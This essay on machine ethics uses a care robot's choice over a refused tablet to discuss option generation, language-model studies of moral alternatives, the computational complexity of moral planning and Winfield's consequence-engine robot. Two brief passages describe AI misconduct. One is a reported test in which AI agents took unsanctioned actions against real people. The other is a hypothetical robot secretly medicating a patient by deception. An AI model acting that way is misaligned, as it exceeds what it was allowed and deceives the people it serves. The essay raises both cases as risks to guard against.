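In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied which actions people treat as possible. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various solutions were possible. Phillips describes the 144 possibilities in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Some were ordinary, like taking a taxi, and some were physically impossible, like levitating to the airport. Others were immoral, like hijacking a car, or irrational, like selling one's own car in return for a ride.

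Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds and half had unlimited time. Both groups judged the ordinary actions possible. People with time to reflect rarely called the immoral and irrational actions impossible, but people in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. Phillips suggests that this error is useful, because immoral and irrational actions are rarely good solutions and ignoring them saves effort.

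Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result for immoral actions, but it may have another explanation. Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler, in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire quickly or slowly, and found that hurried people gave more answers that made them look good. *Rushing towards virtue*, a preprint of the study, proposes that this could partly or wholly explain a number of findings from experiments that rush people. It could explain why people deny that a stranded driver can hijack a car. It explains their denials of irrational actions less well, since nobody looks more virtuous by denying that a driver could swap a car for a ride.

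A more important limit of the experiment here is that Phillips and Cushman supplied all 144 possibilities. They measured how people judge possibilities they are shown, but not which ones people would have thought of themselves.

### Remembered value and present value

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people directly what had come to mind. A cached value is a stored average of how good an action has been in the past, such as "steak is good", and is quick to look up. A context-specific value is how good the action would be in the present situation, such as "tonight's guest is vegetarian, so steak would be bad", and takes thought to work out. Morris and colleagues propose that people use cached values to come up with a few candidates and context-specific values to choose among them. They tested this in nine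 experiments, analyzing data from 3,972 Americans after exclusions.

In the first experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every food they had thought of, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions. For general liking, 66% of the foods were above the midpoint and 13% were below it. For suiting the restrictions, 49% were above and 33% were below. But of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suiting the restrictions and 3% were below it.

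Memories of familiar dinners could have influenced these results in many ways, so three further experiments used the names of the months. Participants first made 132 choices between two months, with each month worth a fixed number of points from 1 to 12. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers told them that the points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. Among the months that came to mind, points had no detectable influence on which one a person chose.

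The effect on what came to mind was real but small. Going by the published coefficients, a month worth 12 points had about 42% higher odds of coming to mind than a month worth 1 point in the first of these experiments, and about 26% higher odds in the preregistered repeat.

Another experiment shows that the habit is hard to turn off. Some people had to name the meal they would most want for dinner, and others the meal they would least want. People searching for a bad meal thought of foods they liked over six times as often as people searching for a good meal thought of foods they disliked. A version with months gave a similar result, but Morris and colleagues call it preliminary because only one of its two rounds of data was statistically significant. All nine experiments depend on people correctly remembering what they had thought of.

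*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews work across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Asking a patient why she refuses is both, so an experienced nurse would probably think of it at once, although the designer of the care robot's menu did not.

### What a machine could take from this

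Morris and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation, which is closer to the problem a builder faces. An agent can perform any of 1,000 actions and has 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one action's context-specific value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25.

| Actions the agent evaluates each time | Cost of one choice | Choices it can make |
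|---|---|---|
| None (it acts on cached value alone) | 25 | 41 |
| The 12 with the highest cached values | 37 | 27 |
| All 1,000 | 1,025 | 1 |

An agent that evaluates every possible action finds the best one, but it can do this only once. Unless cached and context-specific values matched perfectly, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 candidates, and evaluating all 1,000 was never the best strategy. The agent also did much better when it picked candidates by cached value than when it picked them at random.

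These results support giving a machine a learned proposer, but on conditions that a care robot may not meet. The simulation adds up rewards over many decisions, so 26 good dinners make up for one bad one, but good evenings don't make up for harm to a patient. Morris and colleagues say that they are not modelling decisions a person makes once in a lifetime. They also assume that the cached values have already settled on the true averages, which would not hold for a robot in its first week. With only 20 possible actions and a high cost of acting, evaluating every action did nearly as well as the mixed method, so a robot with five or six options should score them all.

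The method will also sometimes miss the best choice in unusual contexts, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose asking for reasons has almost always worked, but this patient has lost her speech after a stroke. The robot's proposer may fill the short list with questions and reminders and never suggest a board of pictures for her to point to.

Copying the moral part of the human shortcut could be useful for the robot's own options, and some philosophers think a good agent rightly fails to consider certain acts, but copying it in the outcome model would be dangerous. In *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips tells Reuell that people think about their own actions differently from the bad things others might do, because never expecting harm would be "a terrible idea". For example, a robot that never considers stealing a patient's painkillers still has to allow for the possibility that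 a visitor will steal them.

### Whether language models find a third way

The most capable learned proposers are now large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested whether these models can go beyond the two options given in a dilemma. They assembled 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 on situations an AI system might face, and added two more options to each.

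One kind of unlisted action is a compromise, which uses a definite rule to keep at least one important aim from each side. The other is a reframed alternative, which changes the conflict, for example by bringing in a new principle or a person whom both sides overlooked. If the care robot had to choose between reminding the patient again and accepting her refusal, a compromise would be to remind her once more at nine and then accept whatever she decides. Asking for her reasons would be a reframed alternative, because the robot would be treating her refusal as a sign of a problem it might solve.

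People wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 language models judged each dilemma. The table shows how often they chose an added option instead of one of the original two.

| Who chose | When people wrote the added options | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

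People liked the added options equally well regardless of who wrote them, while the models chose GPT-5's twice as often. The two columns cover different dilemmas, so GPT-5's options may simply have been better. Choi and colleagues also cannot rule out that language models tend to favor the same style of writing. A builder who has one model propose actions and another score them should check whether the scores partly reflect the wording.

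The result also depends on the prompt. The main prompt included an instruction to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. With a neutral prompt, the share of added options that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose fell from 66.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5's fell from 66.1% to 61.6%.

Choi and colleagues report that models' choices match people's more often when people choose an added option. When people did so, the models also chose an added option 69% of the time in the film dilemmas and 65% in the AI ones. When people kept to the original pair, the models did so only 50% of the time. Most of this difference arises because the models chose an added option in about 60% of all dilemmas. Even a model whose choices were unrelated to people's preferences would therefore match them about 60% of the time when people chose an added option and 40% when they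 kept to the original pair.

For a robot that needs a proposer, the more relevant test is whether models can write good alternatives themselves. Evaluators compared pairs of alternatives written by people and by three models. The table shows the share of comparisons each source won.

| Author | Compromise, overall | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
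| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

Evaluators clearly preferred the models' alternatives overall. The human writers were graduate students and graduates who had to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, so experts with more time might have done better. The models' lead shrinks or disappears on feasibility. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won by far the most comparisons overall, but evaluators found them hardly more workable than the human writers' alternatives, and found Qwen's less workable. Nobody tried to carry out any of the proposals.

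The models also had a lot of help, since each prompt included instructions to propose an alternative and a description of the kind to propose. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find a third option when told to look for one, but not that a model given two options would notice that something was missing.

### What tests with ready-made options measure

An older experiment shows how a test can prevent a model from proposing other actions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. All eight judged the theft justified "when pressed to decide". That pressure is part of the test and discourages answers such as offering to pay in instalments. In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person and saves five, seven models chose to pull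 the lever and one declined to choose. Nobody can tell from a refusal alone whether the model had no view or objected to the choice.

A test of this kind can measure how a model ranks the options it gets, which is a necessary skill. If the care robot's five options were a test question, a model that picked "wait an hour" would earn full marks whether or not it would have thought to ask the patient for her reasons. In Choi and colleagues' data, people chose something outside the original pair about 60% of the time when they could, which suggests that in many of these dilemmas a two-option test records their second choice.

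Some researchers study moral competence, by which they mean the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation and reason from it to a sensible decision. They have a related complaint about how tests present situations. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests concentrate on whether a model's judgements match people's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the danger that a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

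Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspect that ready-made stories inflate the scores because the author has already selected the details that matter. They wrote new scenarios that mix those details with irrelevant ones, and also tested whether models seek missing information. This last test is close to what the care robot failed to do, since asking the patient for her reasons is a way of gathering information.

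Some evidence favours the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on moral stories before and after changes that should make no moral difference. The changes affected how many features the models listed, but the morally relevant ones stayed largely the same. This makes it less likely that the models depend on tidy stories. But a model that identifies a patient's discomfort as morally relevant must still come up with a way to respond to it.

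### Whether a wider generator is enough

A defender of the list-and-pick design can accept all of this and reply that only the list is at fault. If the robot's generator had produced a wide enough range of actions to include asking, the same search would have found it, and the rest of the design could stay as it is. This is correct in the refused-tablet case, where the robot scores asking at 1.4 and picks it once it is on the list.

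The reply is harder to apply in general, because nobody can tell from a list alone whether it is wide enough. A builder could estimate this by asking nurses to write their own suggestions for a sample of evenings and counting how often a nurse's suggestion is better than everything on the robot's list. That count would still miss any good action the nurses also overlooked.

A language model can describe almost any action in words, but the robot has to turn those words into commands. A robot that can only play recorded reminders can't act on "Find out what is worrying her", even though that would be a good suggestion for a nurse. Generating a wider range of actions may therefore also mean rebuilding the robot.

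A wider generator also adds bad actions. Suppose it proposes crushing the tablet into the patient's yoghurt without telling her. She is not very likely to notice, but would be very upset if she did, and she is very likely to swallow the medicine:

−2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.2

This beats all five of the original options. If the generator produces the yoghurt plan but not the option of asking, the robot will medicate the patient in secret. The old menu prevented this without a written constraint because nobody had put deception on it. With a wider generator, the builder has to write down a constraint against deception or give deception a low enough value. Real AI systems carry this risk too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a security test, run with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real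 people and organisations.

A builder can also let the robot decide when to look for more options, as people seem to do. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, report evidence that people build up the set of options as they go. *Choice under Conflict* describes studies in which people were more likely to put off a decision or look for new alternatives when the choice involved more conflict. The basic list-and-pick procedure doesn't do either, and picks an option from the list however poor or closely matched the options are.

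Suppose the robot keeps generating options until one scores at least 1. None of the original five does, so it looks further, finds the option of asking, and stops. But if it generates the yoghurt plan first, which scores 1.2, it stops there without considering asking. A rule against deceiving the patient has to remove that plan before the robot compares its score with the threshold.

Whether an option meets the threshold also depends on where the scale starts. On the alternative scoring, where a missed tablet scores −2, asking scores −0.6, so the robot keeps searching while the patient waits. Requiring an option to score at least 1 more than doing nothing avoids this, because asking scores 1.4 more on both scales.

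## How much computing a full search needs

Suppose the care robot's builder has settled what counts as an option and found a good generator, so the robot has a list of every basic action open to it. The robot still has to check them, and the best plan may combine several, such as fetching water, reminding the patient, and then leaving a note for the nurse. Stenseke uses computational complexity theory, which measures how much work a problem takes, to find out how fast the amount of checking grows as the list gets longer.

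The theory counts steps instead of seconds, because a newer computer performs each step faster but doesn't need fewer steps. Different designs of computer may need different numbers of steps for the same problem, but under the widely accepted Invariance Thesis, the difference is at most polynomial. A polynomial is an expression like n, n² or n³ + 4n, where n is the size of the problem and the powers are fixed. In an exponential expression like 2ⁿ, n is the power, so each extra action doubles the number of steps.

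Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the size of the input. This is only a rough guide to what is practical. A problem that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps to solve counts as tractable, even though that is far too many steps to be useful. And a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical if n is never more than five, because it then needs at most 32 steps.

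### From single actions to whole plans

Stenseke's ten-line search through single actions needs the least computing. Three of its lines run once, and five run at most once per action, so it takes at most 3 + 5n steps for n actions. This maximum grows linearly with the number of actions, from 28 steps for five actions to 5,003 for a thousand.

Scoring each action on several values adds little computing. If the robot looks up health, comfort and autonomy separately for each of five options and adds the results, it makes 15 look-ups instead of five. Even if the number of values grows as fast as the number of actions, the total number of look-ups grows only with the square of the number of actions.

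If the robot can combine up to two of n actions, it has n(n + 1)/2 options to check, which is 210 for 20 actions. It can't avoid these checks by adding up the scores of single actions, because actions affect one another. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious alone but disgusting together.

The care robot's two reminders show the same problem. Reminding the patient now scored 0.2 and reminding her in an hour scored 0.8, so adding the scores gives 1.0 for doing both. But she can take the tablet only once. If the first reminder fails half the time, and the robot gives the second only then, the pair is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A robot that added the scores would remind her twice, even though a single reminder in an hour is better, at 0.8.

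The order of actions can matter too. For example, bringing water before the reminder helps more than bringing it after another refusal. Counting both orders of each pair brings the total to n², or 400 plans for 20 actions, which is still easy to search.

The number of possible plans grows quickly when a plan can contain any number of actions. Each action is either in the plan or out of it, so n actions form 2ⁿ sets, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty set. If order matters, four actions give 4 plans of one action, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four, for a total of 64.

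| Basic actions | Plans of one or two actions, order ignored | All sets of actions | All ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion checks a second, a robot with 20 basic actions could check every set of actions in about a millisecond, but checking every ordered plan would take about 210 years. Checking every set would take 13 days with 50 actions and about 37 years with 60. (Stenseke's preprint mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60 actions, which is the time needed at one check a second.) A computer a million times faster could check every set for only about 20 more actions in the same time.

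These totals assume that the robot never repeats an action. If it can repeat actions and chooses every second between reminding and waiting, it has 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible plans for the next hour, a number with more than a thousand digits. The number of possible texts is also huge. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible replies of 100 tokens. No computer could list them all, and language models instead build a reply one token at a time.

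### When the machine can skip most of the list

Suppose the robot has checked all but one of the 1,048,575 sets. If the value function can be anything, the last set might still have the highest value, so the robot has to check it too. The same is true of any program that can only find out a set's value by looking it up.

No builder could supply such a value function by hand, though, because it would need a separate number for each of the million sets, and more than 10¹⁸ numbers for 60 actions. A real value function has to be a formula or program much shorter than the list of sets, and a short description often has a structure that the search can use.

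The search is easiest when the actions don't affect one another. The robot can then include every action with a positive score and leave out the rest, which takes 20 checks. If the 20 actions fall into four groups of five, and actions interact only within their own group, the robot can find the best choice for each group separately, which takes 4 × 31 = 124 checks. But someone has to know that the groups are independent. A robot that plans meals and medicines separately could serve grapefruit with a drug that grapefruit makes dangerous.

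Some value functions are simple to write down but still lead to a hard search. Suppose the robot has 20 possible tasks for the coming hour, each with a value and a duration. The values add up, but the tasks don't all fit in the hour, so the robot has to find the set that fits and has the highest total value. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

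### P, NP, PSPACE and undecidable problems

The knapsack problem also shows what the names of the main complexity classes mean. Its yes-or-no version is whether any selection of tasks fits into an hour and is worth at least 10. Finding such a selection may take a long search, but the robot can check a proposed one by adding up the durations and the values.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

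A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P and NP are different, no method can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input.

The class co-NP is like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have proofs that can be checked quickly. One example is whether every selection that fits into the hour is worth less than 10. A single selection that fits and is worth 11 proves that the answer is no.

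PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and co-NP, since a program can try one possibility after another in the same memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists think they are harder than NP-complete ones. Many planning problems are PSPACE-complete. Each action changes what the robot can do next, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long, so even checking a correct plan by carrying it out would take too long.

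An undecidable problem is worse still. No program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

### Without a perfect predictor

So far an oracle has supplied the value of each action or plan. A real robot has to estimate what will happen, and this can be intractable even with only two options to compare.

Programs often do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to their effects and includes a small table of probabilities for each effect given its direct causes. For the refused tablet, the network might link a bad night to pain, pain to irritability, and irritability to whether the patient accepts a reminder. Forty yes-or-no facts have about a trillion possible combinations, but if each fact depends on only two or three others, the program can store a short table for each fact instead of a probability for every combination.

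In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities from a Bayesian network, known as exact inference, is NP-hard. This is because a network can represent any logic puzzle. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a fair coin flip, and a final node is true only if the flips solve the puzzle. The final node's probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to compute that probability would also be a fast way to tell whether any such puzzle can be solved.

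Estimating the probability does not help in general. A program guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the true probability would have to return zero for an unsolvable puzzle and more than zero for a solvable one, so it could still be used to tell whether a puzzle has a solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Simulating many random evenings works well for common events but can miss rare ones. If a reaction to the medicine happens once in a million evenings, a thousand simulations will almost certainly miss it.

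A sequence of decisions is even harder to plan when the robot cannot see everything that matters. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true situation is hidden and the robot only gets clues. For example, the robot cannot see the patient's pain, but her answer to a question is a clue to it. An optimal solution accounts for what the robot would learn from each action, so it can include asking her a question just to learn the answer.

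When a robot can't see its full situation, the best next action may depend on everything it has done and seen. With five possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are ten billion different histories after ten steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete when the robot plans for a limited number of steps. If the robot can always see the full situation, and the possible situations are few enough to list, the problem is in P. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that the partially observable problem is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps.

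A related problem arises when a ward has too few carers, such as three robots looking after 20 patients whose conditions can change whether or not a robot is there. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that allocating attention in such cases, known as restless bandit problems, is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Even determining whether the best possible reward is zero is PSPACE-hard. This rules out any fast method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best reward, because the reward it achieved would be above zero exactly when the best possible reward was above zero.

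### Judging a plan that already exists

For some moral principles, but not all, checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out how hard the check is for six principles. They describe a situation by a set of facts, actions that change those facts, a goal, and events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. A person also gives every action and every fact a number, negative for bad and positive for good. The program then receives a plan and decides whether it is permissible.

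| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions has a negative number | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Any harm left at the end would still be there whichever of its actions the agent had skipped | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm left at the end was a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, aims at something good and nothing bad, and does more good than harm | co-NP-complete |
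| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have prevented any of the harm left at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

Stenseke and Balkenius report that a later version of this work gives a linear-time result for a form of deontology that also judges the agent's goals.

The test for harm is hard because the program must try skipping actions in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose the robot turns on the lamp and the radio, and either would have woken the patient. She would still wake if the robot skipped only one of them, so neither action seems to have caused the harm. The program must try skipping both to find that the robot woke her. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,575 sets of actions to skip, the same number as in the earlier table.

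To judge a plan by utilitarianism, the program has to confirm that no other plan could have reached a better state, so judging a plan is as hard as planning. Asimov's law has the same difficulty and is also very strict. In the trolley problem, it forbids both pulling the lever and doing nothing, because either choice leads to the death of someone the other would have saved.

Deontology is fast to check partly because of how Lindner and colleagues set up the problem. Somebody has already judged pushing a man off a bridge to be bad and entered −1, so the program only has to look for minus signs. Similarly, the check takes one step if the care robot's list already marks crushing a tablet into the patient's yoghurt as deception. Without that label, the robot has to work out whether serving the yoghurt would deceive her, which requires knowing what she believes about the yoghurt and what she would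 believe if she were told more.

The advantage also shrinks when the robot has to make its own plan. It can delete every forbidden action before it starts, but then it must find out whether the remaining actions can reach the goal. That is an ordinary planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete in the same framework.

An earlier paper, Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), defined a condition that an action must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and measured the time needed to test each condition. Hedonism needed the least time, and the other two were equally complex. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, consequentialism and deontology both take exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the linear time that Lindner and colleagues found for deontology, and take the conflict as a sign that the subject is poorly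 understood.

The two results probably concern different problems. Lindner and colleagues give the program a moral value for each action, while Reynolds may have included the work of finding out whether an action satisfies a duty. If so, the results don't contradict each other. Following a rule takes little computation once somebody has specified which actions break it, but working out which actions break it can take as much as comparing consequences.

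### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses Turing's result to argue that explicitly ethical machines that learn their principles from data cannot be moral agents.

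Passamonti's argument starts from the general question of whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible. The answer must also be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments, a condition Passamonti takes from moral psychology. Because of the halting problem, a machine cannot know in advance whether its reasoning about such a question will ever end. It might never decide, as in Passamonti's example of a military drone that fails to choose between two actions. Passamonti holds that an agent is not a moral agent unless it is guaranteed to always reach a decision.

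The argument is weakest where it moves from all programs to a particular program. Turing's theorem shows that no single method can determine whether every program stops, but we can still prove that many individual programs do. For example, the exhaustive search over n actions stops after at most 3 + 5n steps. A trained neural network usually performs a fixed number of operations for each output, however it acquired its principles. A builder can also guarantee a decision, though not necessarily a good one, by adding a timer to any program, so that the robot calls the nurse if it hasn't decided after ten seconds.

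Checking for consistency with earlier commitments needn't go on forever either. If the commitments are a finite list of simple statements, the robot can test every combination of true and false, which may be slow but always ends. If they are written in a richer logical language that can make general statements about everything, no program can settle consistency in every case. The halting problem would also matter if the robot had to judge, for any software it might install, whether it could ever give a wrong dose. The argument therefore applies to some tasks a builder might give a machine, but it doesn't show that moral decisions in general are among them.

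Passamonti presents this as a simpler route to Stenseke's conclusion that moral problems are intractable, but undecidability is a different claim. An intractable problem may still have a slow method that always works, such as one that needs 210 years to choose a plan. An undecidable problem has no such method, so the machine may never choose.

### What a builder can do about it

Many real decisions involve few possible plans. The care robot's four active options form 64 ordered plans, which any computer can check immediately. With 20 basic actions, a limit of three actions per plan reduces the number of ordered plans from 6.6 × 10¹⁸ to 7,240. Rules can also reduce the number. If the robot can choose to remind or wait each second for an hour, a rule allowing at most one reminder reduces the number of plans from 2³⁶⁰⁰ to 3,601, one for each second in which it could give the reminder and one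 for never giving it. But a limit may exclude the best plan, for example if that plan needs four actions.

The complexity results also describe the worst case, which a builder may never encounter. If each fact in a Bayesian network depends only on the one before it, a program can work along the chain and discard each fact after using it. For 40 yes-or-no facts, this takes about 40 × 2² = 160 steps. Networks nearly as simple as a chain or a tree are also manageable.

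In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a method that approximates some probabilities in polynomial time, provided the network contains no extreme probabilities close to zero. This condition is a problem for a medical robot, because a rare, fatal reaction to a medicine has a probability close to zero. If a builder leaves that reaction out to make the calculation faster, the robot will ignore the most serious outcome when it chooses an action.

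The computing needed to solve a knapsack problem can depend heavily on how precisely the numbers are measured. If all 20 tasks take a whole number of minutes, the robot can fill in a table with a row for each task and a column for each minute of the hour. Each cell holds the best total value the robot can get in that much time from the tasks up to that row, and depends only on cells in the row above. The robot finds the best selection after filling in about 1,200 cells. If durations were measured in milliseconds, it would have to fill in 72 million. The general problem is NP-hard, but minutes are precise enough for a care robot.

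Accepting a plan that is good enough is another way out, and it need not mean accepting a plan that breaks the rules. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, describes a search for plans that pass the do-no-harm test. It builds on A*, a standard method that extends the most promising partial plan first. Benninger adds a penalty for harm, so that the program ranks partial plans by this sum, lowest first:

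cost so far + weight × number of avoidable harms + estimated cost of reaching the goal

Counting avoidable harms exactly requires testing what happens when each possible set of actions is skipped. One version of the program instead counts all harms, including any the robot didn't cause, and uses that count only to guide its search. When a plan reaches the goal, the program runs the full test and keeps searching if the plan fails. It also keeps partial plans that contain a harm, because a later action might undo it.

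Benninger's program keeps the full moral test, but it may miss the most efficient permissible plan if that plan causes some temporary harm on the way. The test can take exponential time on a long plan, but the program runs it only on plans that reach the goal.

A machine can also save work by storing its answers. Stenseke and Balkenius compared three programs in a simulation with ten recurring situations. The first tried every action and then always searched its records for the best one. The second chose any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. The third searched like the first, but then stored the best action as a rule for that situation. It reached the same optimal results as the first with one-twentieth of the computing.

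The saving in computation depends on the same situations recurring with the same consequences. The program also learned those consequences by carrying out every action once, including the most harmful. This is harmless in a simulation, but a care robot can't give someone an overdose to learn its effects.

### Whether a perfect moral machine is impossible

Stenseke concludes from the results on combinations, prediction, rules and learning that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is well supported if a perfect machine must find the exact best action in every possible situation, in polynomial time. Some of the results assume that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. The results on searching arbitrary sets of actions and on undecidable problems don't depend on that assumption.

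Each part of this definition matters, though. Without the time limit, a machine could solve an NP-hard problem perfectly by working through every case, but the patient can't wait that long. If "every possible situation" becomes "every situation this robot will meet in this flat", the list may be short enough to search in full. A machine that only has to avoid actions somebody has marked as wrong can do so perfectly in linear time, although the marks may be mistaken.

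Stenseke insists on exact answers because even if an approximation is guaranteed to come within some distance of the best answer, someone still has to specify what distance is morally acceptable, and that may differ from case to case. It is fair to ask this of a builder, though it is easier to do for some decisions than for others. A plan that leaves a patient slightly less comfortable than the best one is probably acceptable, but one that slightly raises her risk of dying may not be.

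Many consequentialists would reject the demand for exact answers. Ord (2005) examines their reply that consequentialism is a standard for which acts are right and does not require an agent to keep calculating which act is best. On this view, the agent should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome. A robot that spends the evening comparing ordered plans while the patient goes without her tablet is therefore doing badly, even if it would eventually find the best plan. A quick rule that usually gets her to take the tablet could be the better method.

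This makes Stenseke's result a much weaker objection to consequentialism, but the builder still has to choose a method. There are far too many possible methods to compare, and how well each one works depends on future evenings. A builder can test a handful in simulation and use the best, but won't know how much better an untested method would have been.

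## Predicting what each action would lead to

The care robot's scores depend on forecasts, such as a 0.5 chance that the patient takes her tablet if the robot reminds her now. So far, a person has supplied these numbers. A robot working alone has to produce them before the situation changes.

### A robot that simulated its next moves

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built this step into an e-puck, a wheeled robot small enough to hold in one hand. It drove around an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres containing a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that the software treated as dangerous. A second e-puck, which stood in for a human, could not detect the hole and headed straight for it.

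The team called the predicting part a consequence engine. It was a simulator running alongside the robot's ordinary controller, and it repeated the same loop twice a second:

1. Get the positions and headings of both robots from a camera tracking system.
2. Take about 30 possible moves, each a point the robot could drive to. The points formed a grid of six by five, covering a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal.
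3. For each move, simulate both robots for the next ten seconds, assuming that the proxy human keeps going straight at its present speed.
4. Score each move for how dangerous it would be to the robot and to the proxy.
5. Pass the scores to the controller, which carries out the chosen move.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 moves of ten seconds each. Looking a minute ahead would have left time for only five moves, and looking an hour ahead would have left time for none. The proxy could travel 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so the engine could not predict a fall until the proxy was about that close to the hole.

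Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified case of four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it makes the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead to the right and bumps into the human, although two other moves would have kept the robot perfectly safe.

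With 30 moves, the program calculated the scores by formula. One part of the formula gave higher scores to points near the robot's goal. A stronger part, which applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, gave higher scores to points near that robot. The program then took into account the danger it had predicted for every robot. In the general procedure's terms, the grid is A(s) and the simulator is the outcome model. The simulator produced a single outcome for each move instead of a range of outcomes with probabilities, so the program had no need to average over outcomes.

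When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. With one proxy, it also saved the proxy in every run, by driving into the proxy's path so that the proxy's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The proxy did not travel in a perfectly straight line, but the engine made a new forecast every half-second, and the forecast errors shrank as the robot got closer.

The team then added a second proxy, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*). In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it started towards one proxy, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

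The engine kept no record of its previous choice. The two rescues scored almost the same, so a small change in the robots' positions could reverse their ranking half a second later. Each choice followed the rule, but switching between them wasted the time the robot needed. The successes were also partly due to chance, because the proxies never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and the engine sometimes predicted danger for one of them first.

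Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the proxies, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but a weaker reason for letting the robot change course every half-second, since sticking to either rescue would probably have saved more proxies.

### What came after the consequence engine

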